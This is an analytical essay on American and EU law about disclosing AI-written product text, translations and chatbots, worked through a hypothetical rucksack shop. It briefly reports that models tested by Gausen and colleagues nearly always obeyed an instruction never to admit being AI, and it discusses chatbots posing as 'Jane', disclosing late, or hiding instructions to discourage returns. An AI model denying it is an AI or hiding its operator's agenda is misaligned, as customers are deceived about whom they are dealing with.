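The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it makes, so a page of true sentences can still be deceptive. An omission is deceptive when it leaves uncorrected a false impression that the seller's words or the circumstances of the sale created. In a 1975 case against the car dealer Peacock Buick, for example, the FTC held that a dealer who sells a nearly new used car at close to list price must disclose its past use, because some buyers will assume that this use did not reduce its value. But the FTC has also said that some omissions aren't deceptive "even if providing the information would benefit consumers". It once rejected a proposal to require nutritional information in advertisements, because the need for it depended on each advertisement's claims.

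The closest precedent to an unsigned product page involves souvenirs. In the 1970s the FTC's lawyers accused Leonard Porter and others of selling unmarked goods in Alaska that buyers wrongly took to be handmade by Alaskan natives. The Commission dismissed the complaint because the lawyers hadn't shown that buyers believed this, and it wouldn't infer the belief from the goods alone. A lawyer who objected to the rucksack page would likewise have to show that shoppers assume a person wrote it. Experiments suggest that readers react to unlabelled emails and headlines as if a person had written them, but she would need evidence about shoppers reading product descriptions.

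The shop faces a greater risk from the rule that advertisers need a reasonable basis for their objective claims. Most advertisements that make such claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them, so an advertiser without a reasonable basis deceives its customers even if the claim turns out to be true. If the AI adds that the hip belt "takes the load off your shoulders on a long walk", and nobody has tried the belt or asked the manufacturer, the shop has no basis for the sentence. The specification sheet is a reasonable basis for the weight and the capacity, provided the AI copied them from it. A shop that publishes 3,000 descriptions unread can't be sure that the AI did so, or that it added nothing. Having a person check the text against the sheet would supply the missing basis, but adding an AI label would not.

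Opinions raise a similar problem. The FTC generally does not challenge claims about taste or feel if customers understand whose opinion they are reading and what its limits are, and the seller does not misrepresent the basis of the opinion. When an AI writes that a bag "feels wonderfully light", the claim is not based on anyone having felt the bag. The owner could pick it up and decide whether she agrees.

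The German page contains the same claims as the English one, so the same reasoning applies unless the shop implies that a German speaker works there.

### Customers acting reasonably

A company isn't liable for every misunderstanding. In 1963 the FTC gave the example of the few people who might think that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. But misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable customers is enough, even if their interpretation isn't the most common one. The FTC didn't specify how large that minority must be.

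If a chat window opens with "Hi, how can I help?" and three moving dots, some customers will reasonably think a person is typing. Evidence that most customers correctly guessed it was a chatbot won't help the shop much. Calling the chatbot Jane weakens the shop's position further, because the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable when the seller intended it. If the shop sells mainly to older people, the FTC would ask how a reasonable older customer would understand the window. This matters because older people are worse at recognising AI advertisements.

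Telling customers late in a sales call that they are talking to a chatbot may not protect a firm from a finding of deception. The FTC has found deception where door-to-door sellers misrepresented the purpose of their visits, even though customers learned the truth before buying anything. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a sales chatbot that identified itself late in the call lost fewer sales than one that did so at the start. A firm that used late disclosure would likewise be gaining the customer's attention under a false impression.

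All this assumes that hiding a speaker's identity can be deceptive even when the speaker's statements are true. The FTC (2016) accepted this in a related setting, in its policy on advertisements that look like news or other independent content. It applied the 1983 test to an advertisement's format, which can mislead people about the source even if every claim about the product is accurate. The analogy is imperfect, because a reader who takes an advertisement for journalism doesn't know that someone is trying to sell her something, while the customer in the returns chat knows that she has reached the shop.

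### Materiality

The FTC presumes that some facts are material, including anything the seller expressly claims and most facts about cost, safety, performance and quality. If the shop prints "written by our own staff", it would struggle to argue that customers don't care who wrote the page. For other facts, the FTC may ask for evidence, such as a reliable survey, credible testimony, or proof that people pay more for products with the feature. If the shop says nothing about who wrote a product page, evidence of this kind would be needed to show that AI authorship is material.

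For the FTC, a consumer preference doesn't have to be sensible to be material. It cites a 1934 Supreme Court case about Algoma Lumber, which sold yellow pine as "California white pine". Justice Cardozo wrote that "the public is entitled to get what it chooses", even if it chooses from caprice or ignorance. That reasoning extends easily to customers who boycott firms that use AI. Whether or not the trust penalty is prejudice, it is material if it changes what people buy.

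That is less alarming for the shop than it sounds, because deception requires both a material fact and a misleading statement or omission about it. The product page may well omit a fact that is material to the boycotter, but it probably doesn't mislead her as long as nothing on it suggests a human author. The chat can meet both conditions, as it does with the customer pleading about a late parcel.

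The FTC can also require disclosure when silence is unfair but not deceptive. It did this for home insulation, where sellers had no common way of measuring how well their products worked and buyers couldn't avoid choosing badly. But unfairness requires an injury that buyers can't reasonably avoid, and it is hard to see how an accurate AI-written description of a bag would cause one.

### What the Commission has said about AI

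An FTC staff lawyer wrote in a 2023 blog post that people should know whether they are communicating with a real person or a machine, but this was advice with no rule behind it. According to the law blog Inside Privacy (2026), the Commission's earlier AI work under the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, mostly concerned deceptive claims about what AI products could do. In 2025, for example, it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing found 53% accuracy on general text. In December 2025, however, the Commission set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews.

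The main development of 2026 is the FTC's proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, issued on 1 July. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC would use Section 5 against AI companies that steer their systems towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, and away from what users request or reasonably expect. The statement is aimed at AI developers, but its reasoning could extend to a shop that secretly instructs its returns chatbot to talk people out of returning things. The hidden instruction would be the deceptive part, and a notice reading "This is an AI" would not reveal it.

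The proposal also attempts to override state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state requirements to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models, and the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act as a state law that imposes such a requirement. Tech Policy Press argues that the proposal makes no meaningful case for overriding state law, and the digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the Commission that it can't override state AI laws when Congress hasn't. Either way, a rule that a chatbot must identify itself doesn't change the accuracy of anything else it says, so the FTC's argument barely affects state disclosure laws. The executive order threatens them more directly by asking the Commerce Department to identify state laws that compel AI disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

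### Milk and modified crops

American law had argued for decades about process facts before anyone proposed to label AI text, mostly in connection with food.

In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that genetically modified food needed a special label only if the food itself differed materially, for example because it contained a new allergen. The method of breeding didn't matter. A federal court upheld this approach in 2000, in *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala*, and agreed that consumers' wish to know wasn't enough to require a label. The FDA counted only facts about the food as material, while the FTC counts any fact likely to change a customer's behaviour. By the FDA's standard, AI authorship of an accurate page could never be material, because the words would be the same whoever wrote them.

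Vermont tried to require a label solely because consumers wanted one. Some dairy farmers were injecting cows with rBST, a synthetic growth hormone that increases their milk. The FDA had found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows, but Vermont made shops identify the milk from treated ones, which they could do with a blue label. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), a federal appeals court blocked the law by two votes to one. Vermont hadn't based it on health or safety, and the majority held that "consumer curiosity alone" couldn't justify forcing a manufacturer to make even an accurate, factual statement. The majority reasoned that states could otherwise demand disclosure of any production method, including what grain the cows ate, and that shoppers who cared could buy from dairies that volunteered the information.

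The reasons Vermonters gave for avoiding the milk resemble those raised in the debate on AI text. The trial judge found that they thought the hormone unnatural, feared for small dairy farmers and worried about effects not yet understood. Judge Leval, who dissented, thought these were serious concerns about health, animals and the rural economy, and that the majority had belittled them by calling them curiosity. His dissent is more persuasive than the majority opinion here, since a person who won't buy something because of what it does to farmers isn't merely curious about it. He also thought the dairy companies wanted to hide a fact they knew would lose them customers.

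Even so, the majority's worry about where disclosure would end applies more strongly to the rucksack page than to the milk, because the AI had no part in making the rucksack, whereas hormone treatment was at least part of making the milk. If a state may require a notice about how the shop wrote the description, it is hard to see why it could not also require one about the photographer or the accountant.

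Congress later gave the public some of what the FDA and the appeals court had refused. In 2016, shortly after Vermont's separate law on labelling genetically modified food took effect, Congress replaced such state laws with a national standard for disclosing "bioengineered" food, which became compulsory in 2022. Manufacturers can comply with words, a symbol or a code that shoppers scan. Regulators exempted refined sugar and oils in which tests can't detect modified genetic material, but in 2025 a federal appeals court held that the regulators had wrongly treated undetectable material as absent. American law can therefore require a seller to disclose a process that leaves almost no trace in the product. Congress could also require labels on AI-written product pages if enough voters wanted them, but an agency that had to find a material difference in the product would struggle to justify such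 a rule.

Kysar defended process preferences in the *Harvard Law Review* between these events. He objected that courts and agencies treated a preference about how things are made as a mistake or a whim, although economists usually decline to judge why consumers want what they want. He also thought such preferences could be a form of citizenship. A shopper can't vote in the country where a foreign factory operates, and her own government may be unable to regulate it, so her purchases may be her only influence over it. This argument gives some support to a customer who refuses to fund the replacement of translators, and it explains why the accuracy of the page she received doesn't fully answer her objection. It gives her less support than it would give someone objecting to sweatshops, because she can also press her own legislature to protect translators. Some state legislators have already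 responded to pressure from another group of workers, actors.

### State laws on chatbots

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is the best known of the state rules. It prohibits using a bot online to sell something or influence a vote, with the intent to mislead people about its artificial identity "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving" them about the content of the communication. A firm that discloses the bot isn't liable. But a firm whose bot says only true things about the product seems to have no such purpose, and so no duty to disclose. A prosecutor could argue that a false statement like "I'm Jane" is part of the content. Without a statement like that, the law as enacted probably doesn't apply to the rucksack shop's chat.

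Maine's 2025 law avoids this gap by prohibiting a business from using a chatbot in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing she is engaging with a human, unless it clearly notifies her that she isn't. The rule applies even if the replies are accurate and the business doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A chat window headed "automated returns help" already complies. The law is close to the reliance view, except that a customer doesn't have to show that she was relying on a human for anything.

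Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, requires an ordinary business to tell a customer that she is dealing with AI only if she clearly asks. A chatbot that denied being one in reply would break this rule. People in regulated occupations, such as doctors, must disclose AI use without being asked in high-risk exchanges, for example when an AI collects health information. The law also bars a business from defending itself by blaming the AI for an unlawful statement, so the business is responsible for its chatbot's promises.

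The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2995* (2026) would copy Maine's approach to chatbots and also prohibit using AI to sell or offer goods without clearly notifying the consumer. That clause could well cover the rucksack's AI-written description, because it helps sell the bag. Senators referred the bill to a panel on AI and social media in February 2026.

### AI performers and Pennsylvania's false perceptions

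New York and California have regulated pictures of people. Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose digitally created figures that appear to be real people, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to ABC News' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). The law firm Loeb & Loeb notes that the law applies wherever the advertiser is based, so long as New Yorkers can see the advertisement. If the rucksack shop shows an AI-generated hiker wearing its bag, it must label her even if the picture shows the bag accurately, but it can leave the AI-written text beside her unlabelled. The law also exempts audio advertisements and those that use AI only for translation.

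California followed in September 2026. Actors' unions backed both laws, and MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) quotes Governor Newsom describing California's as a way to protect workers. The law reflects a preference about how ads are made. A customer can learn from the disclosure that the shop didn't pay a model, though she learns nothing new about the bag.

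As written, Pennsylvania's new statute is the broadest of the advertising laws. Governor Josh Shapiro signed the Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act (SB 806) on 22 October 2026, and it takes effect on 21 December. Advertisers must disclose "synthetic content", which is content that AI generated or significantly modified, if it gives people a "false consumer perception" of the nature, origin or authenticity of what is for sale. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pennsylvania AI ads law*, reports that courts can impose a civil fine of up to $3,000.

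The law's supporters have described a much broader requirement. After signing it, Shapiro wrote that any advertisement in the state that uses AI must disclose it. Senator Nick Pisciottano, the lead sponsor, told reporters that an AI-generated advertisement on Facebook would need a disclaimer. But in WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026), Pisciottano describes the law as limited to AI content that creates a false perception.

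The gap is widest for written text. In May, *AI Transparency* (2026), from Senator Nick Pisciottano's office, announced that the bill would require disclosure of AI-generated text as well as pictures and sound, and named product descriptions among the things that can mislead shoppers. The final act's definition of synthetic content includes text, but a separate provision exempts "content limited to text", so an AI-written description on its own is outside the law. One could argue that the law covers a page that sets the description beside an ordinary photograph, since the page as a whole isn't limited to text. That argument would fail if the description is accurate, because the trigger concerns the origin of the goods, not of the sentences, and an accurate description creates no false perception of the rucksack.

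It isn't clear what the trigger does cover. Loeb & Loeb's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026) sets out two readings. The first is that showing a product by means of AI is enough, because viewers think they are seeing a photograph of the real thing. This would cover an accurate AI image of the rucksack, and it matches an example in Pisciottano's publicity. The second is that the AI content must misrepresent the product in some further way. But an advertisement that does that is probably already illegal, and a notice that AI made it wouldn't correct the falsehood, so this reading would require a label where it is least useful. One senator complained during the debate that the bill "does not tell us false as compared to what", but neither chamber changed the wording.

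Business groups had already been pressing for such a limit. Fortune (2024) reported on an earlier Pennsylvania bill that would have required a notice on all AI-generated text, images, audio and video shown to consumers. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry opposed it because it wasn't confined to deceptive material and could expose firms to lawsuits. The Chamber made a similar case against a House bill in 2026, when Riggleman (2026), in *Oppose H.B. 95*, supported an amendment to focus it on deceptive advertising. The version that passed doesn't cover the rucksack page, as the broad version would have.

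The table applies each rule to the shop, assuming that everything it publishes is accurate.

| Rule | What triggers disclosure | The two product pages | The chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | A misleading and material omission | Not without evidence that shoppers assume and rely on a human author | Probably, if the window suggests a person |
| California bot law | Intent to mislead about the bot in order to deceive about content | No | Probably not |
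| Maine | A reasonable consumer may think she is engaging with a human | No | Yes, unless it is already clear |
| Utah | The customer clearly asks | No | On request |
| New York and California performer laws | An AI-generated person in an advertisement | Not for text | No |
| Pennsylvania | A false perception of the goods or services | No | No |

### Compelled speech

Each of these laws compels speech, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. MediaPost reports that the advertising industry fought California's performer law, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". A seller whom the state forces to print "AI-generated" beside a true sentence has a real grievance, since readers believe true statements less when they carry that label.

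The standard test for required disclosures in advertising comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. It called an advertiser's interest in leaving out such facts "minimal", because the First Amendment protects commercial speech largely for the sake of the people who hear it, and they generally benefit from having more facts.

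Chatbot notices fit this precedent well. "This is an AI" is a short, factual statement about the shop's own service, and it corrects a false belief that some customers would otherwise hold. EFF says the FTC's proposal would make the Commission an arbiter of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposal's disclaimers would make matters worse. Requiring a notice that an AI wrote a reply avoids the first problem, because nobody has to judge whether the reply is accurate.

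A compulsory label on accurate product pages is harder to defend, because there is no deception to prevent. The state would need another interest, and courts have disagreed about which interests are enough. In 2014 the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld labels showing the country where animals were born, raised and slaughtered, partly because many shoppers want to choose American meat. The court that decided *Amestoy* has since limited that decision to laws based only on consumer curiosity. A legislature could therefore make a respectable argument for labels on AI-written pages by citing translators' jobs or customers' wish to act on their convictions.

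A state labeling requirement would still face the objection that the label misleads. The shop's lawyers could point out that readers take an unexplained label to mean that AI did all the work, and argue that it would mislead them about a page an employee had reviewed line by line. A state could reduce this risk by letting the shop say who checked the page, or by requiring a label only when nobody had.

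## European rules for chatbots, translations and product text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required firms to label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a competent person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This rule rarely applies to product pages, but Article 50 also covers chatbots, realistic AI-made pictures and hidden markings, so it applies to much of what the rucksack shop does in Europe.

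The European Commission set out its interpretation of Article 50 of the AI Act in guidelines dated 20 July 2026. They are meant to guide the national bodies that enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with authority. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses one. A shop is normally a deployer, but it becomes a provider if it commissions its own chatbot or retrains somebody else's and runs it under its own name.

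The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) adds technical detail, including a 200-token length threshold for marking text. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are about 150 English words. The table applies the guidelines and the code to the shop.

| What the shop does | Notice that customers can see | Hidden marking |
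|---|---|---|
| An AI answers in the chat | Yes, from the start | If the reply is over 200 tokens |
| An employee checks and sends an AI's draft | No | If the draft is over 200 tokens |
| An AI writes the English description | Only if it makes certain claims and nobody has reviewed it | If it is over 200 tokens |
| An AI translates the description into German | As for the English page | No |
| An AI makes a picture that flatters the bag | Yes | Yes |

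### Conversations

A chatbot's provider must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the conversation. A firm in Europe therefore couldn't use the late disclosure that saved sales in the telephone experiment by Luo and colleagues, or have its chatbot introduce itself only as "the dispatcher".

The Commission wants the notice to be explicit. It isn't enough to call the chatbot an "assistant", include a line in the terms and conditions, state generally that the website uses AI, or mention that the system "uses LLMs". The heading "automated returns help" is a borderline case because it suggests that nobody is typing but doesn't clearly say that the customer is talking to an AI. The Commission's example, "You are interacting with an AI system", is safer and only slightly longer.

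One notice at the start of a chat is usually enough. However, the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including complaints handling. A chat about a return can become a complaint, so a customer upset about a late parcel may need a second notice even though one asking about postage doesn't. The chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. For example, it should correct a customer who writes, "Sorry to bother you on a Sunday, you must be exhausted." A supplier would be in breach if its chatbot followed a shop's instruction never to admit to being AI, as the models that Gausen and colleagues tested nearly always did.

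Providers needn't give notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. A broader reading could have let the duty expire, as Walsh expected his red flag law to do. The Commission says the exception should apply only when there is "almost no doubt left", and people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one when they meet it. Providers can't use the exception where the public includes people less likely to recognise an AI, such as children or some older customers. Helpdesk chatbots are among the Commission's examples of systems that must identify themselves.

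An employee who uses AI to help write her replies doesn't have to disclose it, because the customer is dealing with her. According to the Commission, a person must properly review the reply and send it as the customer's main contact. It isn't enough that an employee could have stepped in. An employee who approves 200 AI drafts an hour has 18 seconds for each, which may be enough to confirm that the shop pays the postage but is hardly enough to consider a request for an exception.

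According to Inside Privacy's *Transparency and Disclosure Obligations for AI Chatbots in Consumer Interactions*, EU consumers have no general right to demand human contact when they reach a chatbot, even if a notice tells them it is one, but a firm can't make a chatbot its only contact channel. The article was written before the Commission's latest consumer-law proposal.

### Translations and product text

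The German page is the most lightly regulated of the three cases. The Commission treats AI translation, like spell-checking and removing red-eye from photographs, as a change that doesn't substantially alter what a person supplied, so the translation system needn't mark its output. But readers' preferences in the experiment by Fang, Wen and Lee suggested that the German page needs a notice most.

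The exemption makes sense for a list of weights and pockets, because the claims come from the shop. It makes less sense for a novel, because readers rely on the translator's judgement. The Commission lists AI-generated fantasy novels as outside the duty to label text, so a publisher could sell an unreviewed AI translation of a novel with neither a label nor a marking. The exemption also depends on how the AI produced the text. If an AI translates "40 litres, with a rain cover in the base" from the English page, its output needs no marking, but if it writes the same German words from the specification sheet, it has generated new text, and a long enough description would need a marking.

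The English description doesn't need a visible label either, unless it makes claims about matters like health, consumer safety or sustainability. Stating the weight and capacity doesn't trigger that exception. "Made from recycled bottles" is a sustainability claim, and "the reflective strip helps drivers see you at night" is a safety claim. The AI's sentence about the hip belt that "takes the load off your shoulders" is harder to classify because it could be about comfort or health.

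The Commission treats these claims like news because it thinks their subjects deserve public debate or scrutiny. This is reasonable for claims about recycled fabric, since sellers have an incentive to make their goods sound greener than they are. But a customer who doubts that a bag is recycled needs evidence from the factory, which a label about who wrote the claim doesn't provide.

The shop can avoid the label by having a person review the text and at least check the facts. A second AI can't do this review, and the exemption lapses if an AI substantively rewrites the page afterward. Someone must also hold editorial responsibility, and readers must be able to find their name and contact details easily, for example in the website's terms. These requirements aren't very burdensome. If 200 of the shop's 3,000 descriptions make such claims and each takes five minutes to check, one employee could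 finish in a little over two working days.

The law exempts reviewed text, so a reader who knows the rule can infer from a legally required label that nobody reviewed the text, as with the "not reviewed by a person" label in the example of 1,000 descriptions. But few shoppers will know the rule, and a cautious shop may also label its reviewed pages, which would make the label less informative.

### Pictures that flatter the bag

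The AI Act's definition of a deepfake covers objects, including consumer goods, as well as people. The Commission's examples include an AI-generated picture in an advertisement that misleads people about a product, for example by making it look more appealing or better made than it is. If AI gives a rucksack thicker padding and straighter seams than it really has, the shop must label the picture, even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. Correcting the colours or placing a photograph of the real bag against an AI-generated mountain doesn't normally create a deepfake, as long as shoppers still get an accurate idea of the bag.

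The label doesn't make the flattering picture lawful, because the Commission says misleading advertising remains illegal even when labelled. Customers also still wouldn't know what the real seams look like. The shop should replace the picture.

An accurate AI-generated picture is harder to classify. A deepfake is content that would falsely appear "authentic or truthful", and the Commission explains that authenticity concerns where content came from and how it was made. An AI picture that shows every seam correctly is truthful, but it isn't the photograph that shoppers take it for, so under the definition it seems to need a label. The Commission's product examples suggest otherwise, because they depend on whether the picture misleads people about the goods. Pennsylvania's new law leaves much the same question open. Until a court settles it, the shop can most easily avoid the question by photographing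 the bag.

An AI-generated hiker wearing the bag needs a label even if she resembles no real person, because the Commission also applies the rule to people who could plausibly exist. The Act allows a more discreet label for evidently artistic or fictional work, but the Commission does not extend this to a realistic synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a product's functions. If the shop hires an agency and leaves the use of AI to it, the agency is the deployer and must add the label.

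### Hidden markings on unlabelled text

A page with no visible label may still carry a marking, because the supplier's duty to mark text doesn't depend on what the text is about. Suppliers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty has only recently begun to cover many of the tools that shops use. Text those tools generated before 2 August needs no marking.

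Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so a supplier that follows the code of practice puts a watermark in the wording. Very short text is exempt, which the law firm Freshfields reads as anything under 200 tokens. Short text is hard to watermark because detection is statistical. In one common method, the system favours a secretly chosen half of the vocabulary, which changes from word to word. A human writer would use favoured words about half the time. If watermarked text uses them 60% of the time, a human writer would reach at least 60% by chance in about one in ten passages of 50 tokens, but in only about three in a thousand passages of 200 tokens.

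Most product descriptions are shorter than 150 words, so a researcher who searched shops' pages for watermarks would miss much of the AI text. The Commission's guidelines call for people who might see the content to have a way of checking it, but the code lets suppliers restrict detectors for ordinary text to verified experts, because watermarks in such text are less reliable. A customer who suspected that an AI wrote the rucksack page might therefore be unable to check for the marking that the law required.

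### Do the Commission's reasons fit accurate content?

The web page introducing the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* states the broad principle that people should know when they are dealing with AI or seeing what it produced. The rules are narrower, as the unlabelled rucksack page shows. For chatbots, the Commission's more specific reasons are that people should be able to make informed decisions about what the system tells them, avoid relying on it too much and judge how far to trust it.

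Trust is calibrated when a person's confidence matches the source's reliability. Suppose a customer would be 95% confident in an answer she thought came from an employee, but 80% confident if she knew it came from an AI. The notice brings her confidence closer to the chatbot's actual accuracy if it is right 70% of the time, but further away if it is right 99% of the time. The Commission can reply that she doesn't know how reliable the chatbot is, and that the notice may still improve people's judgement across all the chatbots they use. This is a good reply when many chatbots are unreliable, but it weakens as they improve.

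Accurate answers also change the worry about over-reliance. The customer can safely rely on a correct answer about postage, but she can still overestimate the chatbot's authority to grant an exception.

The best reason for the notice is that it lets her make an informed decision, such as asking for an employee. That reason holds no matter how accurate the chatbot is. She has no comparable decision to make about the rucksack page.

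Article 50 follows this distinction fairly closely. A chatbot must identify itself even if it never makes a mistake, but AI-written text on public matters needs no label once a person has checked the facts and somebody takes responsibility for it. The review doesn't change who wrote the words, so the rule for text is mainly about reliability and responsibility. The Commission doesn't describe this as a principle about what audiences rely on, but its rules mostly fit one. The literary translation is the main exception.

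### Misleading omissions

A shop might cover the AI notice in its supplier's chatbot with a photograph of a person called "Jane". Article 50 requires the provider to identify the chatbot as AI, so that duty may not apply to a shop that merely uses it. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which governs how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale, would still apply to the shop.

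Under Article 7 of the directive, a trader misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed "transactional decision", and the omission is likely to lead that consumer to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, counts as leaving it out. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious.

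The rucksack page probably passes. A shopper needs to know the price, the capacity and who is selling the bag, but it is hard to argue that she needs to know who wrote the text. Evidence that an AI label reduces sales would help to meet the directive's second condition, an effect on the shopper's decision, but not the first, her need for the information. By contrast, a fact is material under the American test if it is likely to affect what customers do. If a shopper who boycotts firms that use AI argued that she needs any fact that would change her decision, her reading would make the first condition add nothing to the second, although the directive lists them separately. She would also have to show that the average consumer shares her concern.

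The directive covers some facts about process. It bars traders from misleading people about a product's main characteristics, which include its method of manufacture. That could cover how the factory sewed the bag, but not how the shop wrote the description, since the description isn't part of the bag. The main characteristics also include after-sales assistance and complaint handling, which matter more here. If the shop advertises that "our team will look after your return" and customers reach only a chatbot, it may be misleading them about after-sales assistance.

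Failing to disclose the AI is also most likely to be a misleading omission in the chat. Transactional decisions include whether to exercise a contractual right, such as a right to return goods. The customer might keep the late present because she thinks an employee has considered her plea and refused it. If she had known that she was talking to an AI with no authority to make exceptions, she would have asked for an employee, who might have accepted the return. Every sentence in the chat was true, but she needed to know that she was talking to an AI before deciding whether to keep the bag.

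Consumer law can also require more than Article 50. The Commission notes that when AI is part of what the customer is buying, traders may have to disclose it before the sale, even if it would be obvious in use. If the shop charged €5 a month for packing advice by chat, the fact that an AI gave the advice could be a main characteristic of the service.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act may soon replace the directive. The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced the proposal on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would repeal the directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without separate national laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet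 to take positions, so the directive still applies. The new rules would take effect 12 months after the act enters into force.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the act would cover physical shops as well as online ones. They also note that it would clarify that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. This might help a customer who stays in a chat only because she thinks a person is reading, although the drafters may not have had free services such as a returns desk in mind.

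Another provision would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that a similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that the existing directive already governs. The new ban could apply to a shop that gives its chatbot a staff photograph and a fake typing delay, even if the chatbot's replies are accurate. It wouldn't obviously apply to an unsigned product description, since nothing about the page's design suggests a human author.

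The proposal's specific rules on AI agents cover systems that make contracts on a consumer's behalf. Consumers would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain kinds or none, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade press report. A buyer's agent might read the rucksack page for her and never show her the text. She wouldn't see a label on the page, but an error in the weight could still lead to the wrong purchase.

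In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves users with too much responsibility. The same criticism applies to a chatbot notice that tells a customer she is talking to an AI but leaves her to search the website for a way to reach someone who can accept her return.

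## Disclosure rules compared

Lawmakers have mostly not required AI disclosure for ordinary product text, so whether the rucksack page carries a notice depends largely on the shop and the companies it sells and advertises through. Google, the games store Steam and the advertising industry have their own rules, which differ on what a publisher should disclose and to whom. Together, the laws and private rules follow five norms, which the table applies to the shop.

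| Norm | English description | German page | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything made with AI | Label | Label | Notice |
| Disclose only in direct interaction | Nothing | Nothing | Notice at the start |
| Answer truthfully when asked | Only to customers who ask | Only to customers who ask | Only to customers who ask |
| Say who reviewed the content and who answers for it | Name of the checker and a contact | The same, from someone who reads German | "No person has checked this reply", and a contact |
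| Mark content for machines only | Hidden marking | Hidden marking | Hidden marking |

### Labelling everything

Requiring shops to label all AI-written text takes the least judgement, because nobody has to decide whether a customer has a good reason to care. It protects shoppers who boycott firms that use AI, and it takes the decision away from owners who have a commercial reason not to disclose.

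In a survey reported by PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, 72% of advertisers wanted industry standards for disclosure, but only 17% thought every use of AI needed disclosing. In a Pew survey that PPC Land also cites, 76% of American adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-made content from human-made content. The survey questions differed, but the gap between advertisers and the public is in the same direction as the one Fang, Wen and Lee found between writers and readers.

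Rijo (2026) reports in *AI disclosure label* that China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated images, audio and video since September 2025. Steam's form is closer to the shop's situation because it covers translation. A developer who sells a game there has to disclose an AI translation that players will read, while a European shop can publish an AI translation of a rucksack page without any notice.

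A rule this broad needs a clear boundary, which platforms have struggled to draw. Rijo recounts that Meta's "Made with AI" label, introduced in May 2024, appeared on real photographs that people had retouched with Adobe's tools. After photographers complained, Meta renamed it "AI info" within two months. The new wording is harder to object to but gives viewers less information.

Honest publishers can also disclose more than the rules require and be criticized for it. The blog post *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* describes the backlash after the remake's Steam page disclosed AI use. The developer said the finished game would be human-crafted. If so, Valve's narrowed rule didn't require the disclosure, according to the post.

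Developers who don't disclose their use of generative AI on Steam risk little. 80 Level calls Steam's disclosure mandatory but poorly enforced, and Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* says more games probably use generative AI than admit it. Once Valve has approved a game, developers have to contact its support staff to edit their survey answers, so reporting AI-written dialogue added in a later update takes extra effort.

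People who think disclosure is owed could accept this norm, though Fisher's argument doesn't cover ordinary sales copy. People who hold the reliance view reject it for the two pages, and people who think accurate content needs no disclosure reject it entirely.

### Disclosing only in conversation

The advertising industry has chosen a narrower rule. In January, IAB (2026), the trade association for digital advertising, published a voluntary framework that bases disclosure on whether AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-created. Two of its examples resemble the rucksack shop and need no label: a clothing brand whose staff review hundreds of product descriptions drafted by AI, and a travel company that uses AI to translate its website into 15 languages. A chatbot in an advertisement needs a label if it simulates human interaction, and the notice must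 appear at the start and stay easy to find.

The IAB revised the framework in August. Marketing Dive reports that its recommendations didn't change, but the new version specifies the label "AI-powered" for conversational agents. That label is a poor choice for a returns desk because a customer could take it to mean that an employee is using clever software, and the European Commission has said that vague references to the technology aren't enough. The framework covers only advertising and marketing, so it probably doesn't apply to the returns chat on the shop's own site, but Maine's law and the EU's AI Act do.

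Requiring an AI to identify itself to customers protects someone pleading about a late parcel, and it takes only one line of text. It can reduce sales for firms that sell by phone, as the experiment by Luo and colleagues showed, but some of the lost sales depended on customers not knowing that the caller was an AI.

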